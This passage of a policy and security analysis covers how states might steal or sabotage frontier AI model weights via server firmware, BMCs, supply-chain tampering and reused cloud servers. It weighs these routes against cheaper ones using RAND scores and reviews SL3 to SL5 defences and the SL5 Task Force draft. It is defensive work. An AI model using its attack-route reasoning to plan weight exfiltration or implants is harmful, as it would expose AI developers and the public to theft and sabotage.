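*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes to narrow this gap by compressing text before it leaves, since text is generally easier to compress than weights. It also suggests, more radically, that the most capable models send out only a few bits at a time, in answer to questions from a less capable model outside, which would then write the full reply. Compression also helps the thief, as Brown and colleagues' experiment shows, so the defender's gain depends on how much further text and weights can each be compressed.

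#### Every way out, including the management network

The limit also has to apply to all servers combined. If an operator allowed each server 10 megabits per second with no overall limit, 100 servers together could send 1 gigabit per second, and 1 TB could leave in 2.2 hours. A strict limit on the network that carries users' requests also achieves little if traffic from backups, system logs or remote support can leave by another connection with no limit.

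The management network is the easiest network to overlook. A well-run cluster keeps its BMCs on this separate network, so a transfer limit on the main network doesn't cover them. A BMC's port is commonly rated at 1 gigabit per second. The BMC probably couldn't read data from its host that fast, but at a hundredth of that speed it could send 1 TB in 9.3 days.

A strict limit on outgoing data should disrupt a management network very little, because its large files, such as firmware updates and disk images, mostly travel towards the servers. The servers mainly send back sensor readings, logs and the occasional remote console session. An operator could therefore set a much lower outgoing limit than on the network that serves users, and investigate any BMC that sends gigabytes. If a company rents its servers, the provider usually runs the management network and would have to set the limit.

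Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. The eight cache drives in a DGX B300 hold about 3.8 TB each, so a technician who removes one for repair could be carrying a readable copy of an entire model, unless the operator has locked the drive or encrypted the weight files.

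## Whether a state would choose firmware over other routes

A state that wants a frontier model's weights today would probably try stolen logins, insiders or a badly protected copy before firmware. Those routes are easier, and they seem to be open at the leading AI companies. Firmware becomes more attractive if a company closes those routes, or if the state wants to keep its access for years or be able to disable the servers. AI is making firmware flaws much easier to find, but it helps less with installing an implant and keeping it hidden.

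### Access that states have and most criminals lack

A criminal group usually has to reach firmware over a network, but a state may be able to reach it before the buyer first switches the server on.

#### Intercepted shipments

The NSA's 2008 catalogue includes implants that its staff installed by intercepting servers on the way to their buyers. Interception bypasses the buyer's network defences and lets the attacker add hardware as well as alter firmware. A state wouldn't need to tamper with a whole order, since one or a few servers can hold a complete copy of a model used for inference. But it would need to know which shipment was going to which data centre, and to get access to the servers along the route. That is easier for the US government than for a foreign government when the buyer is an American company. A foreign state may have better access to the factories that make the parts.

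Attestation should reveal altered firmware on such a server if the operator checks before putting the server into service. The check covers only firmware, so it might miss an added chip.

#### Pressure on suppliers

A state can secretly own a supplier, hack it or use the law to get information from it. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to RAND, this ownership gave them access to dozens of countries' secrets over many decades.

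The best-known recent hack of a supplier hit SolarWinds, a US company that makes network management software. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's 2024 study, describes it in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A group thought to be sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into SolarWinds' updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further malware. They had undetected access for roughly 14 months. If a state did the same to a company that makes server firmware, the implant would pass both signature checks and attestation.

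Chinese law also helps the government collect flaws. According to Nevo, any researcher or organisation with a presence in China must report the vulnerabilities it finds to the government, which passes them to its hackers, and there are severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. The law would presumably apply to an engineer in China who found a flaw in a BMC. Nevo adds that capable attackers elsewhere can break into the channels through which people report flaws to manufacturers, which would give them a steady supply.

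#### Stolen signing keys

RAND thinks only very well-resourced attackers are likely to get secrets such as Intel's or Cisco's firmware-signing keys. That may be a little too optimistic, since extortionists published MSI's keys in 2023. Even when a company is careful enough to keep its keys from criminals, a state has more ways to get them.

#### Reused servers

Some cloud providers rent out whole physical servers, and a customer might leave an implant on a server before the next customer gets it. Eclypsium showed that this was possible in 2019, in a finding called Cloudborne that Moore includes in a history of BMC research. Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and gave the server back. When it rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling BMC firmware before passing a server to another customer.

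Anyone who can pay the rent can use this route, not only states. Suppose a provider has 5,000 identical GPU servers, an attacker infects and returns ten of them, and an AI company later rents 1,000 at random. The company would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one infected server. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the attacker would pay less than $6,000 a day for the ten servers.

Frontier developers are less exposed to firmware implants left by earlier customers, because they often rent entire new clusters on long contracts, and few others have used those machines before them. Providers can also block customers from writing to firmware, as Amazon does with Nitro. The risk is greater for a company that rents extra capacity at short notice from a smaller provider.

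### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

The most famous claim of a state implant in server hardware remains unproven. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese operatives had added a tiny chip to Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that Apple and Amazon were among the companies that received the boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied the story, and Bloomberg stood by it.

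#### Whether such a chip could work

A. Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, examined the technical side of Bloomberg's report in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. Bloomberg's pictures showed a six-pin component, about 1 by 2 millimetres, between the BMC and the flash chip that probably held the BMC's firmware. An implant there could alter the firmware as the BMC read it.

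A chip that small probably couldn't supply a whole new firmware image, but Markettos thought it might not have to. A small change could make the BMC fetch its operating system from the network instead, if the BMC's boot loader had this option enabled, which Markettos called a substantial "if". Markettos found no sign that the board's BMC chip, an ASPEED AST2400, required signed firmware. Markettos concluded that the story was technically plausible but that there were "few facts, and much supposition".

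Readers of the article raised several objections:

- A hardware engineer wrote that a chip in the position shown wouldn't be connected to anything, and that the genuine flash chip would be sending data on the same wire. The reply was that the attackers could have altered the board's design files and made their chip's signal the stronger one.
- Another reader thought that the pictured part looked like an ordinary radio component, and that Bloomberg's artist might simply have needed a picture of a small chip.
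- An administrator of computing clusters pointed out that in a well-run data centre the BMCs can't reach the internet. A reply conceded that this part of the story didn't fit perfectly, though a BMC might be able to send data through the host's network card.
- Some asked why the attackers hadn't just put malicious firmware on the board at the factory. One answer was that buyers often update the firmware, which would remove it, whereas an added chip would survive.

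#### What the missing evidence means

Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. This would be fairly strong evidence against the story if there had been thousands of them, because companies eventually sell or scrap their servers and many researchers would have liked to find one. It is weaker evidence against a small operation that altered a few dozen boards for chosen buyers.

The story's technical plausibility doesn't count for much in its favour either. IRONCHEF, in the NSA's catalogue, had already combined an implant with added hardware ten years earlier, so people had good reason to think a state could do something like this. But the public evidence that China did it to these boards is poor. RAND's list of supply-chain attacks includes a Chinese attack on the hardware of top US companies, apparently the same one, but with the word "allegedly".

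### RAND's estimates of what each attacker can do

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table shows the entries most relevant to comparing firmware with other routes.

| Route | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-tier state attacker (OC5) |
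|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending access already gained | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained agent as an employee | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
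| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Obtaining secrets such as firmware-signing keys | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking the physical protection of hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND has no entry for firmware, but the last five rows are all relevant to it. The row that looks closest, services and equipment, covers everything from GPUs to printers and chat software, so its high scores are weak evidence about firmware in particular. The scores for signing keys and protected hardware are more informative, and suggest that the defences around firmware are among the harder things for a state to defeat. However, an attacker would not need the key if the signature check had a flaw, as Supermicro's did.

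An attack also succeeds only if each of its steps does. If we assume that a step scored 5 works 90% of the time, a step scored 3 works 50% of the time, and the steps are independent, a top-tier state attacker who tries to trick an employee, extend that access and find a less secure copy of the weights would succeed about 73% of the time. One who tries to get in through an unknown flaw, extend that access and obtain the signing key needed to install an implant would get that far about 41% of the time, and would still have to reach the weights. This calculation is crude, but it shows how one difficult step can make the whole route less likely to succeed.

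#### How far to trust the scores

The scores are rough averages of what experts told RAND, which interviewed 32 people for the study. The experts' views on physical access, supply chains and human spying varied widely. They also agreed less about states than about criminals, so the columns for states are the least certain part of the table.

RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. A frontier developer should be harder to attack by most of these routes, especially those that ordinary security products address. Hardware security keys, for example, stop many attempts to steal logins. But where a route consists of defeating a specific defence, such as protected hardware, RAND did assume that the target had that defence. The table may therefore exaggerate how much easier the ordinary routes are at a company with stronger security.

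People were an even bigger worry in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated human spying and staff mistakes as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, even amateurs. But an employee can give away a technique in a conversation, while stealing weights means getting a very large file out of the building.

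### Why firmware may be unnecessary

The main argument against firmware is that a state probably doesn't need it. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3 and that their security is well below what a company needs against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to.

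Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic's own August risk report says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, has good enough security against the most capable attackers, so the disagreement is mostly about how far short its security falls.

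If that is right, a standard state operation could probably succeed with ordinary methods. RAND's examples show how far these can go:

- Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft, NVIDIA, Okta and Samsung, mainly by tricking people and hijacking phone numbers.
- Hackers based in China took tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management, using a login stolen from a subcontractor.
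- Attackers got user data from Uber through backups in a less secure part of its systems.

Insiders can also be easier to recruit than people expect. RAND points out that a spy doesn't have to say which country they work for, or that they work for a country at all. The spy could tailor the story to the employee's views, for example by posing as a transparency campaigner to someone who wants AI companies to be more open. Hiding the country's identity also lowers the risk to the state, because an employee who reports the approach doesn't know who was behind it.

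A state may not need the weights if it can use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In 2024, RAND had given even a top-tier state attacker only a 40–60% chance of succeeding with this method. But distillation produces a different model, which may be less capable than the original. It also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't use, so a state that wants an unreleased model would still have to steal it.

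None of these people says that firmware attacks are useless to a state. The claim that easier routes make them unnecessary is inferred from RAND's scores and what is known about the companies' security. It seems right for a single theft today, but it depends on security staying about as weak as it is now.

### When firmware would be worth the trouble

#### If a company closes the cheaper routes

Nevo and the RAND study give the best reasons for taking the harder routes seriously. RAND argues that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what a state will do, because states reuse their tools. A state that already has an implant for a common BMC only has to adapt and install it. The scale of past programmes supports this. In 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites, US agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations and had plans for millions of implants, though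 not all of these would have been in firmware.

Nevo also estimates that companies have never heard of about 98% of the components in their infrastructure. Nevo said that GPU firmware was usually unaudited, unlike much other firmware. Gu and colleagues have since studied NVIDIA's design in detail, but outsiders still can't inspect much of the code. A company that trains its staff well and protects its logins could still have weaknesses in its GPU firmware.

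Suppose a firmware operation costs $10 million, RAND's budget for a standard state operation, and works half the time, for an average of $20 million per success. If each attempt to trick an employee and take the weights costs $100,000, a company would have to stop more than 99.5% of those attempts to make firmware cheaper per success.

However, the state can't keep trying forever, because each failure may alert the company. Ten attempts at 0.5% each would give it only about a 5% chance of success. A state that badly wanted the weights might therefore turn to firmware well before the estimated cost of the cheaper route rose above that of firmware.

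The easier routes are also hard to close completely. One expert told RAND that classified networks that are supposed to have no outside connection communicate with the internet by accident about 300 times a year. If governments can't fully isolate their secret networks, an AI company with thousands of employees and customers probably can't isolate its own.

Defending against the easier routes would also make firmware attacks harder. An attacker may need an administrator's stolen login to install an implant, and needs a way to send the weights out afterwards. Better login security and limits on outgoing traffic hinder both steps. A state might also combine routes, for example by recruiting a technician to install an implant. According to press reports cited by RAND, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme involved front companies set up to get a single mechanic into the plant with a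 USB drive.

#### If the state wants to stay for years

A stolen model loses some of its value when better ones appear. A company that releases a frontier model every four months would release nine in three years, and a state with lasting access could try to steal each of them. The chance to steal repeatedly is a better reason for a firmware implant than any single theft. It matters less if the state wants to use a model for something dangerous, since, as Nevo points out, the model remains just as dangerous after the company releases a better one.

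Lasting access doesn't always require firmware. The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for about 14 months with ordinary software, and RAND says that most advanced attackers persist for years before anyone finds them. A firmware implant gives a state an advantage once a company discovers the intrusion, resets its passwords and reinstalls its servers, because a state without one then has to start again. Firmware is therefore most useful as a backup for access that the state has gained another way.

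A state that uses a firmware implant as insurance has to keep it working as firmware and servers change. If the company finds the implant, other targets may start looking for it too, and the state could lose access in many places at once. A state would therefore probably reserve such an implant for targets where it expects to need it.

#### If the state wants to do damage

Firmware implants are better suited to sabotage than to stealing weights. A state that controls a cluster's BMCs could switch off or erase thousands of servers whenever it chose, as iLOBleed's operators did on a smaller scale. It wouldn't need to read the weights, so encryption and confidential computing wouldn't stop it, and it would have almost no data to send out. An implant could also damage the firmware itself, and staff might then have to repair each machine by hand.

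RAND's scores don't cover sabotage, because the study is about theft. Sabotage may also be possible without an implant, since the software that manages the BMCs can already reach all of them. But an implant could survive a clean-up and stay dormant until a crisis, which makes it more valuable to a state preparing for a conflict than to one that wants a copy of a model.

### How AI changes the cost

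A state's advantage in firmware used to come partly from having enough skilled people to study it. Moore's 2026 project shows how much of that work AI models can now do. Moore's team used 38 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads or writes) over about a month.

| Stage | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Measuring how common the flaws are | 50% |
| Materials and notes | 15% |
| Reproducing flaws and emulating devices | 14% |
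| Drafting advisories | 10% |
| Developing exploits | 6% |
| Unpacking and analysing firmware | 5% |

Attackers could skip much of this work, because they don't write advisories and a state with one target doesn't need to scan the whole internet. Without the advisories and the scan, the total falls to about 15 billion tokens.

The models generated only 161 million of the 38 billion tokens. The rest was text they read repeatedly, which AI companies usually charge much less for. At illustrative prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the whole month's work, which produced 123 confirmed flaws, would cost about $23,000. Even if the real bill was ten times as large, it would be well within the $1 million budget that RAND assigns to a criminal group for one operation.

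#### What the token counts leave out

The 6% for exploit development is a share of tokens, so it leaves out the time of the people who directed the work. Moore's team also had unusual expertise and physical servers to test on, so the low figure doesn't mean that exploits are easy to develop. Moore's records include 396 write-ups of failed experiments, about three for each confirmed flaw. Four rounds of bombarding devices with malformed input caused no crashes.

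The models also missed some weaknesses. Moore gave eight models the same HPE firmware and compared their answers against a list of 12 weaknesses. All eight found six, but each of the two hardest was found by only one model. Some models described a security check that didn't exist. Human experts therefore still had to decide which answers were right, though a state could afford to employ them.

AI models can search code for weaknesses, but a state still has to get onto the management network, install the implant, avoid detection and send the weights out. Even Moore's project hadn't finished the step from the BMC to host memory on ASPEED chips.

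#### Whether AI favours firmware over other routes

AI also helps with the other routes. RAND expected writing convincing messages to trick employees to be among the first kinds of attack that AI improved. In the calculation above, the state prefers firmware when an attempt to trick an employee has less than a 0.5% chance of working. If AI halved only the cost of a firmware operation, that threshold would rise to 1%. If AI also halved the cost of attempts to trick employees, the threshold would return to 0.5%.

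AI may nevertheless help firmware attacks more than other routes, because expert labour is a larger part of their cost. Tricking employees, for example, was already cheap. AI may help smaller states and criminal groups most, since they could never afford a team of firmware specialists. The most capable states already had such teams, so they gain less.

AI also makes a secret flaw less likely to stay secret. A 2017 RAND study found that a typical flaw remained unknown to outsiders for about five years after an exploit developer discovered it. Google and Anthropic found the EDK II flaw independently within about four months. If defenders keep searching at this rate, a state that builds an implant around one secret flaw may lose the use of that flaw much sooner than before, and will have to keep finding replacements. The benefit to defenders depends on how quickly operators install the fixes.

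### Known thefts of frontier weights

No government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, by firmware or any other route. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak required a firmware implant. LLaMA spread online after Meta had begun sharing it with researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

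These cases are modest evidence that the easiest way to get weights is through people with legitimate access, but they are little evidence about what states would do. A leak becomes public because somebody posts the model online, whereas a state would keep its copy secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about. A state could therefore have stolen frontier weights already, and the lack of a confirmed case doesn't indicate which route it would have taken.

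## What protection against top-tier states requires

No AI company yet appears able to protect its weights reliably against a top-tier state attacker. The most promising plan is to assume that the attacker already controls the host and to let only the accelerator decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's current GPUs have only some of the features this plan needs, and suitable chips may not exist by 2028 or 2029, when the SL5 Task Force wants this level of protection to be available. No US government rule appears to require AI companies to protect their weights this well.

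### Keeping implants out, or denying the host the weights

An operator can try to keep implants out of the host by updating firmware quickly, isolating the management network, and using roots of trust and attestation to find altered firmware. Or the operator can assume that some implants will get in, and make sure the host never has the unencrypted weights or their key.

| | Keep implants out | Deny the host the weights |
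|---|---|---|
| What has to be trustworthy | Every component that could lead to the weights | The accelerator, the key service and the approved software, plus the host processor in NVIDIA's design |
| If a state controls one server's BMC or UEFI | It can probably get the weights | It should get only encrypted data |
| Effect on sabotage | Makes it harder | Almost none |
| Available now? | Yes, with gaps | Partly |

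A state needs only one gap to defeat an operator who relies on keeping implants out. Suppose ten components could each give access to the weights, and a state has a 10% chance of having a working attack on each, independently of the others. It would have a 65% chance of at least one working attack. With only three such components, the chance would be 27%. The real benefit of having fewer components would probably be smaller, because a state with fewer targets would work harder on each one.

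The other strategy is still needed even if the host never has access to the weights, because a BMC implant could shut down the cluster or stay in place until someone finds a flaw in the accelerator. RAND's benchmarks include both strategies, with more emphasis on keeping the weights from the host at the higher levels.

### RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5

RAND's 2024 study lists the measures a company would need at each security level, and each level includes everything from the levels below. These are the measures that matter most for hardware and firmware:

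| Level | Main hardware and firmware measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Install critical updates on production systems within seven days, including firmware. Keep weights on machines that do no less secure work. Buy from suppliers that have passed a security review | 2 |
| SL4 | Audit the source code of all hardware. Verify each device automatically before it joins the network. Use confidential computing. Route outside connections through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code | 4 |
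| SL5 | Use only hardware that the company developed itself or that a highly reliable source, such as a national security agency, recommends. Formally verify critical components. Inspect devices on isolated networks for tampering, for example weekly | 8 |

RAND's seven-day deadline at SL3 is stricter than most organisations' firmware practice, but it helps only once an update is available. HPE's fixed firmware for CVE-2026-97631 has build dates about three weeks after the public advisory, so an operator could have met the deadline and still been exposed for about four weeks.

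An AI company probably can't do the SL4 source-code audit alone. In 2024 RAND called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap, and much of NVIDIA's firmware is still closed to outsiders. NVIDIA would have to show the code to the AI company or to an auditor they both trust.

RAND also sets stricter conditions for confidential computing than simply switching it on:

- The hardware has to resist physical attacks, which GPU products did not do in 2024.
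- The key that encrypts the weights has to be created inside the protected environment and never leave it.
- Only audited, signed code may run there, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

NVIDIA still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, so its product doesn't fully meet RAND's conditions even for SL4. The success of TEE.fail suggests RAND was right to include physical attacks.

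#### A vault that can run the model

At SL5, RAND wants every copy of the weights to be either on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of hardware security module. An ordinary hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves, run or fine-tune the model, and have no way to output the weights. The hardware would enforce this output restriction, so a signed but malicious program couldn't override it.

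RAND expected companies to serve their models to the public from such devices, but knew of none that existed. It also did not resolve difficult design questions, such as how thousands of these devices would share weights during training. The specification also needs work, because RAND wants the casing to meet "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

#### Independent layers

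RAND counts a security layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had broken all the others. If a state had a 50% chance of getting through each independent layer, it would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time.

Firmware makes it hard to build independent layers of defense. A server's Secure Boot, BMC login and update checks may all contain code from one supplier, and a single stolen signing key could defeat several checks. A company that counts these as separate layers would overestimate its protection.

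### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed doesn't imply that they endorse everything in the standard.

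Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep the model on a network with no outside connection. The draft offers much less to a company that also serves the same model to the public from ordinary servers, because a state could steal it from those servers instead.

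#### What the accelerator has to do

The last column of this table combines the draft's comments on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with what is known of NVIDIA's design.

| Requirement | What the accelerator has to do | Does Blackwell do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated root of trust | Prove its identity with a key built in during manufacture, check its own boot and report what it loaded | Largely |
| Memory isolation | Keep the host out of memory that holds sensitive data, under rules the host can't override | Only with help from the host processor |
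| Encrypted links | Encrypt all data sent to other accelerators, and verify them without relying on the host | Encrypts the links, but the host processor helps to set up the protection |
| Signed firmware | Reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host | Yes, unless the check has a flaw |
| Signed programs | Check the signature on every program it runs, including the operator's own | Only with help from the host processor |
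| Tamper protection | Protect the processing cores and memory where data is unencrypted | Physical attacks are outside NVIDIA's threat model |

Of the draft's requirements, memory isolation would protect most against implants in the host. NVIDIA's design still trusts the host processor, but under the draft the accelerator itself would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, as in Ascend-CC. A state that controlled UEFI, the BMC and Linux, and could also exploit a secret flaw in the host processor, would still get only encrypted data.

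Signed programs are necessary because a hostile host could otherwise have the accelerator run a program that copies out the weights.

Signatures alone don't fully solve this problem. For example, one approved program might move data within the accelerator's memory, and another might send results to the host. Each is harmless by itself, but a hostile host might run them in an order that sends out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no defence against it.

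The draft suggests two defences. The accelerator's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of programs, as Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the company could combine many small programs into a few larger ones and verify that no combination of these leaks weights. The company could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would be more work for its engineers. The draft leaves open whether either defence is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into how models work internally.

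#### Trust in the chip maker

These requirements protect the weights from the host by placing more trust in whoever designs and makes the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want chip makers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design and production, and companies to inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays.

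They also want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. This should catch a design that doesn't work as promised, but it is a weak defence against a state that tampers with a few chips. If 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 had a backdoor and the company tested 100 at random, it would have only about a 10% chance of testing at least one of them. Even if it did, the tests might not reveal the backdoor.

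For encrypted connections between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the traffic. It has no equivalent requirement for accelerators. Running every calculation on two makers' chips wouldn't help, since each chip would need the weights and a state could attack whichever was weaker.

#### BMCs, UEFI and other components

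The draft's detailed firmware requirements apply only to accelerators. It leaves the boot integrity of all other components to company policy and existing frameworks, mainly CNSSI 1253, the US government's rules for choosing security controls for national security systems. Thiergart and colleagues say CNSSI 1253 requires boot checks on components that support them. That requirement would cover most BMCs and UEFI firmware in recent servers, but perhaps not a power supply or an older drive.

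This omission is reasonable in a first draft about measures with long lead times, because operators can already buy servers with roots of trust for the BMC and UEFI. It also matters less for theft if the accelerator blocks access from the host. But the draft is also meant to keep models available and unaltered, and a state with implants in the BMCs could still switch off every server. A later version will need to cover BMCs in more detail to protect against sabotage.

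Some of the draft's other rules would make it much harder for a state to install an implant by getting a technician to plug something into a server, or by reaching a BMC from an engineer's stolen account. Nobody could enter the secure area alone, and visiting technicians would need a constant escort. Only tested and signed software could run inside the enclaves that hold weights.

#### Whether the chips will be ready

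The Task Force's target date leaves little time for new hardware. Chip makers have to include most of the accelerator features before they finish a design, because a firmware update can't add a missing circuit. If a chip takes three years to go from early design to large deliveries (an illustrative figure), a feature first considered in March 2026 would arrive in early 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question. NVIDIA may be closer to supplying them than this suggests, since it already has encrypted links, signed firmware and attestation, and its newer Rubin generation may improve on Blackwell. But NVIDIA would have to stop relying on the host processor and start protecting against physical attacks. AI companies would probably have to ask for these changes together, because one customer may not have enough influence over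 a chip that NVIDIA sells to many others.

### Government guidance and rules

US government advice on BMCs is much less demanding than SL5. *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, a joint information sheet issued by the NSA and CISA in June 2023, advises organisations to change default passwords, put BMCs on a separate network, install firmware updates and monitor the firmware's integrity. An operator who did all this would avoid many of the weaknesses that Moore found three years later. But the advice is voluntary, and much of it aims to keep attackers off the BMC rather than protect data once they control it.

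A CISA directive from the same month binds only federal civilian agencies, giving them 14 days to remove a management interface from the public internet or put a separate access control in front of it.

Classified work has stricter rules. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of the SL5 standard's controls, cloud providers that handle secret information for the Pentagon must meet a standard called IL6, which includes CNSSI 1253. The SL5 draft builds on IL6, but a commercial AI company doesn't have to meet IL6 for its own weights, however valuable they are. The Pentagon also wrote a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in its own use of AI (DoD, 2025).

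No US government standard for the security of AI data centres appears to have come into force in 2026. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says there is no agreed set of safeguards for each level of AI risk. It proposes that the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence and intelligence agencies write one within six months. The SL5 Task Force is pursuing voluntary standards. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes work with NIST and AI companies on industry standards.

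Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should take on much more of the responsibility for securing frontier AI companies, treating their security as a national security matter rather than a private business decision.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons companies won't spend enough on security by themselves. A company bears only part of the harm from an attack, and one that spends heavily may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo's example of the first problem is a foreign state planting a backdoor for a future war, which does the company no harm in peacetime. A dormant BMC implant fits this description well.

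### What AI companies have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to claim that they can stop top-tier state attackers.

Anthropic is the most explicit about this. According to Faisal's summary of its August 2026 risk report, the company says its security isn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so this applies to all its most capable models since then. The company considers both the most capable states and sophisticated insiders beyond what its current safeguards can handle. It says it is investing heavily to improve.

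Nevo reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is meant to stop capable individuals but not stronger attackers.

Nevo, a critic of OpenAI's policy, read it as making no commitment to concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would significantly raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. A lack of specific public promises doesn't prove that a company's security is weak, and both companies may have strengthened their commitments since 2025.

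The reviews reportedly found OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If that is right, they would have to move up at least two levels to reach SL5. One of the SL4 requirements is an audit of GPU firmware, which they can't do without NVIDIA.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-tier state operation. They broadly agreed that good basic security is important and that confidential computing is the best next step. RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

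#### The case that the measures would fail

Sceptics point out that a company has to use its weights, and that protecting weights in use is much harder than locking a file away. Some doubt that any measures could give weights in daily use even an 80% chance of escaping theft during two years of a top-priority state operation. A state can combine hacking with bribery, blackmail and tampering in factories, and a written standard can't cover every method.

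Governments' own security failures give some support to this view. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) describes how China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, although the US government had strong reasons to protect them. The attackers started with less secure contractors and used them to reach others. An AI company also depends on many suppliers, including the makers of its BMC firmware, network cards and GPUs.

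Many companies had to be able to read the F-35 plans, but model weights could in principle be readable only inside a few thousand accelerators. The theft of the plans is therefore better evidence against trusting every supplier than against a design that needs to trust very few.

SL5 measures could be worth having even if they failed against the most determined attacks. A state can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, so a company that stopped nearly all standard operations would force the state to use one of its most valuable teams, and perhaps an undisclosed vulnerability it would rather save for another target.

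#### The case that nobody would adopt them

Sceptics find it even less likely that companies would accept the cost and inconvenience. Isolated networks slow researchers down, and few companies could replace most of their hardware suppliers. Organisations that say they want very high security often refuse the measures it requires, adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. For example, an AI company might switch on NVIDIA's confidential computing and call this SL5 protection, even though it would still depend on trusting the host processor.

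Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, thought commercial incentives could get companies to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5. Ladish guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish was still optimistic about the technical side, since protecting weights doesn't seem to need new fundamental science.

#### The Task Force's answer

The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that today's best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the current path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. It therefore wants companies to prepare, rather than adopt everything now, so that they could switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The 2026 draft uses six months.

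This is a good answer to the objection that SL5 would slow research today. A company could keep its normal working methods until a model became dangerous enough, or a threat clear enough, to justify the change. Nevo makes the same argument and proposes starting with small government pilot facilities that only run finished models, followed by larger secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The Task Force is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*.

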